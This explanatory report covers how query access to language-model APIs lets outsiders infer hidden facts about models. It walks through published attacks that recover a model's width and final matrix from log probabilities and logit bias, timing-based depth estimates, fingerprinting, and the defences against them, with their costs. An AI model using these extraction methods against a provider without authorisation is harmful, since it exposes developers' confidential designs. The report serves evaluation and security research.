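# What query access lets evaluators infer about unreleased AI models

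## What an evaluator sees through a query interface

Developers of the leading AI language models mostly keep the models' weights, the learned numbers that produce every answer, on their own servers. Customers send text to a model and read its replies through a query interface, usually an application programming interface (API). Evaluators, the government bodies and outside organisations that test a developer's model, often use a similar interface, sometimes before the model goes on sale. They don't see the weights, but a model's replies depend on its size, its training data and how it splits up text, and researchers have inferred several of these facts from replies. A developer that lets a government test an unreleased model may therefore reveal more than test scores. It is harder to determine how much of that information any paying customer could learn after launch anyway.

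### From prompt to next token

When a user sends a question, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model works on these numbers rather than letters. The numbers pass through the model's layers one layer at a time, and the last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width.

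A final matrix then turns the hidden vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, put the whole computation in one line, which in simplified notation reads:

softmax(W · g(x))

Here x is the prompt, g(x) is the hidden vector and W is the final matrix. The hidden vector is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the smallest of Meta's open LLaMA models, which Carlini and colleagues use as an example, W turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores. They later used this difference in size to recover the width of commercial models.

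Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write zᵢ for the logit of token i and T for a setting called the temperature. Then the probability of token i, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give it, is:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature sharpens them to roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The system draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

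A log probability is the logarithm of one of these probabilities at a temperature of 1. In the toy case, the three log probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and the gaps between them are the same as those between the original logits. An interface that returns log probabilities therefore gives the evaluator the logits of the tokens it lists, apart from one unknown constant added to all of them.

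### What comes back, and what the user may set

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's interfaces, a reply includes the text, the number of tokens in the prompt and in the answer, the number of answer tokens used for reasoning, and the reason the text stopped. On models that allow it, the user can also request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, with their log probabilities.

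Log probabilities are the most informative of these channels because they show part of the distribution from which the model samples each token, while a sampled token shows only one draw. They are becoming less available on the newest models. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log probabilities, including all the xAI models available there and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. The migration instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* require customers to remove log probabilities and temperature from any request that uses reasoning, and customers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra. On Google's developer forum, users in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* described the feature failing from one day to the next. When J_Kvt asked in another thread, *Missing logprobs support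 in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, the reply was that the system was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log probabilities.

Developers only partly reveal reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide to this feature in its Claude models, customers get either a summary of the trace, written by a different model, or nothing. Anthropic may also refuse requests for the model to reproduce its reasoning in the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers summaries, but it reports the exact number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic bills for the full hidden trace, so customers of both companies can tell how long the model worked on a problem.

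Response time can also reveal something about a model, though how much is uncertain. Carlini and colleagues leave timing out of their own attack, but cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as the model recovered the sizes of all its hidden layers. A remote evaluator doesn't have that access. Speed also depends on how the developer chooses to run the model, so response time alone would be a poor guide to size. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), for example, describe a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at double the price.

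Evaluators can learn less from error messages and refusals. An error can show that a model no longer supports a feature. Anthropic labels some refusals by category, such as "bio" or "reasoning_extraction", which tells the sender what kind of request triggered a safeguard.

The settings let a user steer what the interface returns. Besides temperature, which runs from 0 to 2 on OpenAI's interface, the user may be able to set a logit bias, a number between −100 and 100 that the system adds to a chosen token's logit before sampling. In the toy vocabulary, a bias of 2 on the least likely token raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.42. With a real vocabulary, a bias can push an unlikely token into the short list of tokens whose log probabilities the interface reveals. A cap on length lets an experimenter pay for only one token of output.

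A developer can open or close each of these channels separately for each model. GPT-6.1 Terra, unlike Astra, can run with reasoning off, which lifts the ban on log probabilities in OpenAI's instructions. On Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, a request that sets the temperature can return an error, but token counts are still available. The same text produces more tokens than on the previous Haiku because the tokenizer is new. Developers are not obliged to give evaluators and customers the same channels.

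### The facts developers keep private

A model's depth is its number of layers. Width and depth largely determine the parameter count, which is the number of learned weights and the usual measure of a model's size. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so its total parameter count may be many times its active count. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another.

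OpenAI withheld the size, architecture, data and training method of GPT-4 in 2023. Carlini and colleagues attribute such secrecy to two stated reasons, competition and the worry that attacks get easier as more becomes known. On the commercial side, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that better algorithms, to which architecture contributes, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns a design trick saves substantial money. Datasets are expensive to assemble, especially those built on human feedback, and may contain users' private data. Secrecy may also help a developer defend against copyright claims.

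The published discussion covers rivals much better than governments. Its coverage of governments focuses mainly on guarding weights for national security. The government uses in the table are inferences from the nature of each fact.

| Fact | What a rival could do with it | What a government could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Width, depth, parameter count | Estimate training and running costs; judge whether a gain came from scale or from method | Check a developer's declared size; gauge a foreign developer's computing power |
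| Mixture-of-experts design | Copy a cheaper way to serve a large model | Avoid mistaking total size for running cost |
| Tokenizer | Look for clues to the mix of languages and code in the training data | Link an unnamed model to a known family |
| Training cutoff | Guess when training ended and when a release is due | Estimate how fast a foreign developer gets from data to product |
| Scores of successive checkpoints | See how quickly the next product is improving | Forecast when a dangerous ability will arrive |
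| Outputs in bulk | Train an imitation by distillation | Build up a domestic model the same way |

Some of these facts are secret only until launch. OpenAI's public model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, its price and its maximum input length. Before launch, the cutoff date would have given a competitor some information about OpenAI's schedule. The page does not list the model's width or parameter count.

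### Four kinds of inference

People speak loosely of "extracting" information from a model, and the word covers four different activities.

One thing an evaluator can infer is which model, or which version of it, is behind an interface. The log-probability method of Chauvin and colleagues is an inexpensive way to do this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. These values vary between identical requests, partly because servers process many users' requests together, so the researchers repeat the query and compare the averages from two interfaces, or from one interface on two dates. They then shuffle the samples between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large.

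One method for detecting changes to a model was tested on 290 altered versions of five small open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models, it scored 0.915, while two methods that read ordinary text scored 0.878 and 0.670. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two. The method could detect changes as small as one step of further training, although every method had trouble with a light form of retraining that adjusts a small set of added weights. The test shows that a model changed, but not what changed. To identify an unlabelled model, an evaluator would need reference samples from known models.

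Estimating a property is a different task because the answer is a fact about how the model was built or trained, such as a width of 4,096 or a cutoff in April. Evaluators can derive some properties almost exactly from the mathematics of the output. They can estimate others, especially parameter count, only within wide margins, because they must assume that the unknown model resembles models whose size is public.

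Evaluators' job is to measure capabilities, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. A score on such a test reveals little about how the developer built the model, but if the model is unreleased, the score itself may be sensitive. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may be unable to do it or may be refusing, so evaluators ask for a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals or filters weakened or removed. They also want log probabilities because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, reading a probability directly from the interface saves running the same question many times to get an average. Log probabilities also leak information about the model's architecture, even though evaluators don't want them for reverse engineering.

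Someone can copy a model's behaviour without knowing how the model was built. Carlini and colleagues distinguish accurate copies, which match the original's performance on some range of tasks, from high-fidelity copies, which give nearly the same output on every input. Distillation is meant to produce an accurate copy. Researchers have made high-fidelity copies of small networks of particular types, but their methods do not scale to commercial language models, so in practice the concern about copying is about distillation.

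### Inferred, or simply told

An evaluator may also know a model's size because the developer disclosed it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for this kind of information, which includes documentation, training details, data and internal test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) likewise treats information supplied by the developer as separate from access to the model. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can withhold a document, or share it under a confidentiality agreement so that both sides know what was shared, but may not know what an evaluator has inferred from the model's outputs.

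Many people in the field want more disclosure. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should receive confidential information directly and under strict controls, as financial auditors do, because most outside assessment today relies on public information and public products. Even with that access, evaluators could still use inference to check what the developer says. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer has an incentive to show evaluators one version of a model and sell another. A test like the single-letter one could reveal the switch if both versions return log probabilities.

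### Black, grey and white boxes

Casper and colleagues borrow three grades of access from software testing. Black-box access, or query access, lets the evaluator send inputs and see outputs. White-box access opens the whole system, so the evaluator can inspect the weights, the activations (the values inside the network as it runs) and the gradients (which show how changes to the weights would alter the result), and can train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing some activations or the sampling probabilities. They also describe a form of grey-box access close to white-box, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

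Researchers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count log probabilities and further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Casper and colleagues reserve further training for white-box access or its pale-grey equivalent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses grey-box to mean access to a deployed product's logs and system prompts but not to the model's internals. Carlini and colleagues call the models they attacked black boxes, although the interfaces returned log probabilities. Their usage fits the question of leakage better, since log probabilities are part of the output and the user sees neither weights nor internal computations.

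The labels also don't reliably indicate what access an evaluator has that a customer lacks. Charnock and colleagues classify raw reasoning traces, checkpoints from several points in training and reduced-safeguard models as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends prompts and reads replies. OpenAI and Anthropic do not show customers raw reasoning traces. Yet under the same scheme, a customer who pays for an older model that returns log probabilities has some grey-box access.

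## Recovering a model's width from its output probabilities

Width was the first design detail that outsiders recovered exactly from a large commercial language model. Two teams did this independently and published in March 2024. Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the interfaces behind products like ChatGPT. They had a working version in November, warned the companies with vulnerable interfaces in December, and waited 90 days before publishing. The other team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, collected the data for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. Both methods rely on the same linear algebra.

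### Why the outputs reveal the width

Write z for the list of logits, h for the hidden vector, W for the final matrix and d for the model's width. The last step of the computation is then:

z = W · h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns, with the entries of h as the weights. These lists all lie in a d-dimensional subspace of a much larger space. The smallest LLaMA model's 32,000 logits, for example, can vary in only 4,096 independent directions. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

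Take a toy model with five tokens and a width of two, and let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, −1). For the hidden vector (1, 2), the fourth token's logit is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Three prompts might produce the following:

| Hidden vector (not visible to the user) | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 7, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2, 4, 6, 0) |

Someone who sees only the right-hand column can check that the third list is 0.8 times the first plus 0.4 times the second. Any further prompt would also give some mix of the first two lists. The number of independent lists, called the rank, is 2, which is also the model's width.

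Carlini and colleagues prove that the rank cannot exceed the width. The two are equal if W has d independent columns and the prompts produce d independent hidden vectors, which is very likely once there are more prompts than dimensions. They illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048. The rank rose with each new prompt until it reached about 2,048, then stayed there as they sent more.

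Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no list is ever an exact mix of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular values, which measure how much a table of numbers varies in each of its independent directions, from largest to smallest. The three lists above have singular values of about 12.8, 2.6 and 0. If rounding changed the last logit in the table from 0 to 0.01, the third singular value would become about 0.005. The rank would then strictly be 3, but the second singular value would still be more than 500 times the third, while the first would be only about 5 times the second. The researchers take the width to be the number of singular values before the largest proportional drop.

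The log probabilities need one more adjustment because their unknown constant changes from prompt to prompt. If left in, these constants would add a spurious direction and raise the count in the toy example from 2 to 3. Finlayson and colleagues remove them by subtracting each list's average from all its entries.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the width to within one dimension for five of six open models, including 8,192 for the largest LLaMA model. They attribute an error of one on Pythia-1.4B to how that model normalises, or rescales, its hidden vector before the final matrix. One common scheme, LayerNorm, first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension, while a rival scheme skips this step. The researchers used this difference to build a second test, which correctly distinguished the two schemes on open models and found signs of LayerNorm in two OpenAI models.

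The sixth model was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, but the method measured 757. When Carlini and colleagues looked at its hidden vectors directly, they found only 757 distinct directions at the model's normal precision. At a higher precision all 768 appeared, though the last dozen or so were far weaker than the rest. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly fewer than its actual width. Storing the weights at lower precision doesn't seem to affect the result much, since the method measured the same width for a LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight.

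### Getting logits from a commercial interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned every logit. OpenAI's returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users set a logit bias on up to 300 tokens. Together, these were enough to work out the values for the other tokens.

Let R be the likeliest token for some prompt and i a token too unlikely to appear in the top five. The user adds a large bias B to token i, which pushes it into the list. Softmax subtracts the same quantity, log S, from every score, where S is the sum of the exponentials of all the biased logits. The two log probabilities that come back are then:

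y_R = z_R − log S

y_i = z_i + B − log S

Subtracting the second line from the first removes log S, which the user doesn't know, and leaves:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

(Carlini and colleagues print this with a minus sign before B, which appears to be a slip. The formula that Finlayson and colleagues derive agrees with the version here.)

In the toy model's first row, the fourth token is the most likely, with a logit of 4, and the fifth is the least likely, with a logit of −1. Adding a bias of 10 to the fifth token produces log probabilities of about −5.01 for the fourth and −0.01 for the fifth. The formula gives −5.01 + 0.01 + 10 = 5, the true gap between 4 and −1, and the rank calculation requires only such gaps.

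Each request has five visible places, one of them taken by R, so it yields four logits. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 25,000 requests, and the user needs a list for each of several thousand prompts. But the user can recover the width from any fixed set of tokens larger than the width, so the number of requests grows with the square of the width and not with the size of the vocabulary.

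Carlini and colleagues cut the cost further by making the model repeat one token. They put a large bias on that token, so the model kept writing it, and a smaller bias on four others, so those always filled the rest of the top five. Each repetition lengthened the text and so acted as a new prompt, and one request returned the four tokens' logits for every one of these prompts.

Finlayson and colleagues faced a different problem because OpenAI's interface gave slightly different answers to identical requests. They suspected that several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They left two tokens unbiased in every request. The gap between their log probabilities doesn't change with the bias, so the researchers used it to identify which copy had answered and avoid mixing numbers from different copies.

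### What the two teams found

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its models that were available in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
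| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It asked the researchers not to publish the two gpt-3.5-turbo figures, but didn't object to the other three because it was already retiring those models. The confirmation is unusually strong evidence for a method of this kind, because outsiders can rarely check what they infer about a commercial model with its developer.

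Finlayson and colleagues did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo, but it is less certain. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities for under $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They treated this as an upper limit, since faulty outputs can only increase the number of directions, and guessed that the true width was 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference.

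That guess may be right, but models don't always follow the convention behind it. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of the four original LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608 (nine times 512) would fit the raw reading even if no outputs were corrupted. The figure OpenAI confirmed privately doesn't help an outside reader choose between the two widths, and the two teams tested different versions of the model.

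Finlayson and colleagues then used the width of gpt-3.5-turbo to estimate its size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, and models that are unusually wide or narrow for their size often perform worse, so the researchers thought it likely that gpt-3.5-turbo used about 7 billion parameters for each token. They acknowledged that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts. This estimate is much weaker than the width measurement because it depends on their guess about the width and on the assumption that OpenAI's designs resemble published ones.

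### What the final matrix gives away

The calculation that counts the dimensions also recovers the final matrix, W, but only up to an unknown linear transformation. If a developer doubled every entry of W and halved every hidden vector, no logit would change. More generally, the developer could multiply W by any invertible d × d matrix and undo the change in the layer before. After Carlini and colleagues accounted for this transformation, their copies of the ada and babbage matrices differed from the originals by less than 0.0007 per entry on average. For comparison, random weights were off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

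The final matrix is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it holds about 131 million of the roughly 7 billion weights, or less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no way to reach the layers below it. Their argument works because the last step is purely linear. The logits are a fixed matrix times a vector, so they stay inside a flat slice. The earlier layers apply non-linear functions, and even one of these stops the attack because it bends the slice, so rank no longer measures anything useful.

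Nobody has found much use for the stolen last layer either. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, and Finlayson and colleagues argued that knowing the width wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. In principle, an attacker could get a nearly exact copy of the layer, because companies often store weights in 4 or 8 bits and only one of the candidate matrices would fit the limited set of values this allows. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding that matrix is intractable in general, though particular cases might be easier. A customer could also monitor the last layer to learn how a developer's fine-tuning service works.

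The width is probably more useful than the matrix to a rival or a foreign government, since comparing the widths of two models from one developer may show whether the newer one is bigger.

### From a flat slice to an ellipse

A model's outputs are confined more tightly than the rank suggests. Almost all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the final matrix, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Multiplying by the matrix stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid with as many dimensions as the model is wide. Carlini and colleagues showed in an appendix that fitting this ellipsoid would determine the final matrix up to a rotation, leaving about half as many unknowns. They tried it only on a very small model because the fitting was too slow for anything large.

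Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, turned this difficulty into a way to identify models. Each model has its own ellipse, so a single complete list of log probabilities is enough to tell which model produced it. In a test with open models from four developers, outputs were closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. This was true even after the researchers shifted the outputs into the wrong model's flat slice, a forgery that defeats identification by the slice alone.

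Checking an output against a known ellipse is easy, but finding an unknown ellipse through a query interface takes a very large number of outputs. An ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. The toy model would need 5 outputs, and a model of width 4,096 would need about 8.4 million. Finding only the width of that larger model takes only slightly more than 4,096 outputs. Each output takes a number of requests proportional to d, and the prompts must get longer as d grows so that they all remain different. The total number of requests therefore grows as d³ log d.

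The computation grows even faster than the number of requests, because the fitting step solves about d² equations in d² unknowns, which takes on the order of d⁶ steps. Doubling the width multiplies the requests by a little more than 8 and the computation by 64. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the requests alone would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting on ellipses of 8 to 256 dimensions and extrapolated to thousands of years for a model of that size. They warn against taking the extrapolation literally, but the attack is clearly impractical at production scale with the methods they know of. They also acknowledge that this difficulty falls well short of a cryptographic guarantee and that someone may find a shortcut.

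The developer, who has the weights, can calculate the ellipse directly. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that developers could give it to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether a model produced a particular output, without holding the full weights. An evaluator could do this, but only for models whose interfaces still return log probabilities.

### Defences and what they cost

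The simplest defence is to remove logit bias. Carlini and colleagues note that Anthropic had never offered it and so was never vulnerable. Without it, a user sees a different handful of tokens for each prompt and can't easily compare the lists. In 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method that could recover full outputs from such an interface. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since estimated widths without logit bias, though much less exactly. Removing logit bias would hurt ordinary customers, who use it to block unwanted words, force answers into a fixed format or imitate the effects of further training. Offering a list of forbidden tokens instead would still let them block words and would stop the attack.

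OpenAI and Google chose the milder restriction of limiting the use of logit bias and log probabilities together. OpenAI's change took effect on 3 March 2024. A user in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* had been setting a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the API would return log probabilities for only those tokens. After the change, the bias still affected the generated text but not the returned log probabilities. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some of its models.

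This restriction makes the attack more expensive without preventing it. At a temperature of zero the system always picks the token with the highest logit, so a user can raise the bias on another token until the system picks that one instead. The smallest bias needed is the gap between the two logits. In the toy model's first row, the fifth token overtakes the fourth once its bias passes 5. The user can find the gap as precisely as needed by halving the range of possible values with each request. Carlini and colleagues' best version adjusts many tokens at once and takes 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 when the bias changes the reported log probabilities. They estimate that no method could use fewer than about half as many requests. By the ratio of 3.7 to 0.25, the $200 measurement of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would have cost around $3,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a competitor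 or a government.

Tighter limits on the two settings do little to prevent users from recovering the width, as long as the log probabilities still respond to the bias. Carlini and colleagues considered an interface that shows only the top token's log probability and allows only one bias value, −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 raises the top token's probability by an amount that depends on how likely the other token was. In the three-token example from the introduction, lowering the second token's logit raises the first token's probability from 0.67 to 0.79, from which the user can calculate that the second had a probability of 0.24. This method takes one request per logit, though the results are less precise.

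An interface that accepts a bias and returns only the chosen token may leak slightly more than researchers supposed in 2024. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the actual logits, not just the gaps between them. Computers round large numbers more coarsely than small ones, so adding the same bias to two sets of logits can produce different winners even when the gaps are identical. They used this to reconstruct the final matrix of a small open model, with 512 tokens and a width of 64, again up to a linear transformation. The main method relies on a prompt's logits staying exactly the same between requests, which commercial services often don't ensure. A developer can also block the leak easily by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

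Log probabilities can reveal a minor design detail, the numerical precision of a model's logits, even when the user can't set a logit bias. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues took the 20 values from a single request and searched for a constant that, when added to each, would give numbers that a given storage format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format.

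Another option is to add noise to the logits, and most of the obvious ways of doing it fail. Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, tested several on Mistral-7B, an open model of width 4,096:

- Adding the same noise to every prompt's logits hardly changes the rank.
- Fresh noise on each request disappears when the attacker repeats the request about 40 times and takes the average.
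- Multiplying each list of logits by a random number damages the model's answers but leaves the list inside the same flat slice.
- Sorting the noise so that it preserves the order of the tokens fails for a more surprising reason, which is that the order alone carries enough information to reveal the width.

Noise generated from the hidden vector with a secret key did work. This method gives a repeated prompt the same noise every time and gives different prompts unrelated noise. The noise has to be fairly strong. When the researchers shifted half the logits by 0.1, the drop at 4,096 was still clear, and it disappeared only at shifts of about 1. Noise strong enough to work reduced the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 57.8% to between 44.8% and 55.3%.

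Boyle and colleagues also propose a gentler version, which passes the logits through a curve that preserves their order, then adds the keyed noise. It resisted every attack they tried and kept the MMLU score at about 56.6%. The most likely tokens remain mostly the same, but the probabilities are much further from the original ones than under plain noise, so this version is a poor choice where evaluators need accurate log probabilities.

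Carlini and colleagues suggest several other measures. A developer could limit how many biased requests a customer may send for one prompt, but a limit based on the model's width would reveal that width, and a customer could get around any limit by using several accounts. The developer could also look for suspicious traffic. Measuring even a small model took up to two million requests, which ought to stand out, although researchers have evaded similar detectors before. Adding a non-linear step in the middle of the last layer would remove the bottleneck but make the model more expensive to run. Finlayson and colleagues mention existing designs without a bottleneck, but switching to one would mean training a new model.

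The two teams disagree about whether developers should prevent the leak. Carlini and colleagues treat it as a vulnerability and recommend that companies design interfaces with security in mind. Finlayson and colleagues would rather leave it in place, because it does developers little harm and lets customers check which model they are paying for. Developers have mostly followed the first view in their public products, but they can choose differently for evaluators. If a developer gives an evaluator log probabilities that respond to logit bias, the evaluator can again measure an unreleased model's width by the cheaper method.

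The developer could also make the model appear wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues describe how to add columns to the final matrix after training and feed them random noise, weak enough to leave the model's answers almost unchanged but strong enough to look like real dimensions. They made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. An evaluator with only query access therefore can't treat a measured width as proof of the model's true width.

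## Estimating width, depth and size through a restricted interface

Developers have mostly closed off the cheap way to estimate a model's width, which uses logit bias. Ellis and colleagues designed their method, NightVision, for interfaces that offer neither logit bias nor a list of likely tokens. It needs only the log probability of each token the model writes and the time the model takes to reply. The log probabilities are used to estimate width, and the response times are then used to estimate depth and parameter count. All three estimates are rough. Estimating width is also very expensive, while the timing measurements cost almost nothing.

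### Which models still return log probabilities

Ellis and colleagues describe one log probability per generated token as the least that modern interfaces reveal. That was already doubtful in October 2025, when Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to return log probabilities, and only for a handful of models. They somewhat understated availability, since Google had added the feature to Vertex AI, its cloud service, that July, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, and Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from every xAI model they could access. Since then, both OpenAI and Google have withheld log probabilities for important new models.

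| Models | Log probabilities for customers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI's instructions allow them with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Yes for the written token, with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by one user's account |
| xAI's models | Yes in 2025 |
| Anthropic's Claude models | No in October 2025 |

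GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are not in the table because their November entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) doesn't mention log probabilities. The evidence for the GPT-5 models comes from users who compared results in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. With reasoning off, they got the log probability of the written token from all four models they surveyed, but requests for two or more likely tokens failed on every model except GPT-5.1. NightVision assumes almost exactly this single-token access. Another user later got 20 likely tokens from GPT-5.4. For Google's models, J_Kvt reported that log probabilities still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, while a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* said they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

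A customer can therefore run all of NightVision mainly on older or cheaper models. An evaluator could run it on an unreleased flagship only if the developer left log probabilities enabled for testing.

### Finding the width from sampled tokens

As in the 2024 attacks, the evaluator needs a table of log probabilities, with one row per prompt and one column per token. Logit bias let the earlier researchers fill in any cell. Without it, the evaluator can fill in a cell only if the model happens to write that token in reply to that prompt.

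NightVision fills the cells by sending the same prompts repeatedly. Ellis and colleagues sent each of 20,000 prompts up to a million times and requested one output token each time. Ordinary prompts would be useless for this because the model would keep returning the same few tokens, so they searched for prompts after which no single token is very likely. These turned out to be strings of five random characters from sets such as Arabic, Braille, emoji and mathematical symbols. The search changed the best prompt one character at a time and kept the versions whose most likely next token had the lowest probability.

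They also raised the temperature to 2, but that alone wasn't enough. For one of their good prompts, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 14% at 2. For a more predictable prompt, the shares were 95% and 34%.

Many cells remain empty even so, and the rank calculation needs a full table. Ellis and colleagues remove whichever row or column has the largest share of gaps, recount, and repeat until no gaps remain. Here is a small example:

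| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | seen | seen | seen | – |
| Prompt 2 | seen | seen | seen | seen |
| Prompt 3 | seen | – | – | – |

Prompt 3 is missing entries for three of the four tokens, so the evaluator drops it first. Token D is then missing from one of the two remaining prompts, so the evaluator drops it next. That leaves a full table of two prompts and three tokens. The real table must keep more prompts and more tokens than the model's width, so a model of width 4,096 needs over 4,096 prompts that share over 4,096 tokens.

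NightVision's singular values decline gradually, whereas those in the 2024 attacks dropped sharply at the model's width. To locate the width, Ellis and colleagues square the singular values and apply the arctangent function, which squeezes large numbers together and leaves small ones almost unchanged (10 becomes 1.47, 1,000 becomes 1.57, and 0.01 stays at 0.01). The strong directions then form a plateau and the noise forms a tail. An algorithm finds the sharpest bend in the curve between them and rounds its position up to the next multiple of 128, since developers usually choose multiples of 128 as widths.

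On OLMo-3 7B, an open model of width 4,096, the algorithm narrowed the search to between 3,585 and 4,730, and its estimate before rounding was only a few dimensions off. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same width, it searched between 1,655 and 3,077 and so could not have found the right answer, because even a million samples per prompt had not exposed all of the model's dimensions. In such cases the method gives only a lower limit. An evaluator might notice the problem if the estimate kept rising with more samples, but wouldn't know where it would stop.

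### Finding the depth from response time

Before a model writes anything, it has to process the prompt, a stage called prefill. In each layer, the model compares the prompt's tokens with one another, so doubling the length of the prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For long prompts this work outweighs everything else. If the reply is only one token long, the response time is then approximately:

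T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

Here T is the time, L the depth, ℓ the prompt's length in tokens and d the width. The constant α covers fixed delays, and β reflects the speed of the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues find α and β by timing models whose width and depth they know. They then time the target at several prompt lengths, plug in their estimate of its width and solve for L.

Suppose a known model with 32 layers takes one second longer on a prompt of 40,000 tokens than on one of 20,000. If the difference is 1.5 seconds for a second model of the same width on the same server, that model has about 48 layers. Subtracting the two times for each model removes the fixed delay, which is the same for both prompts.

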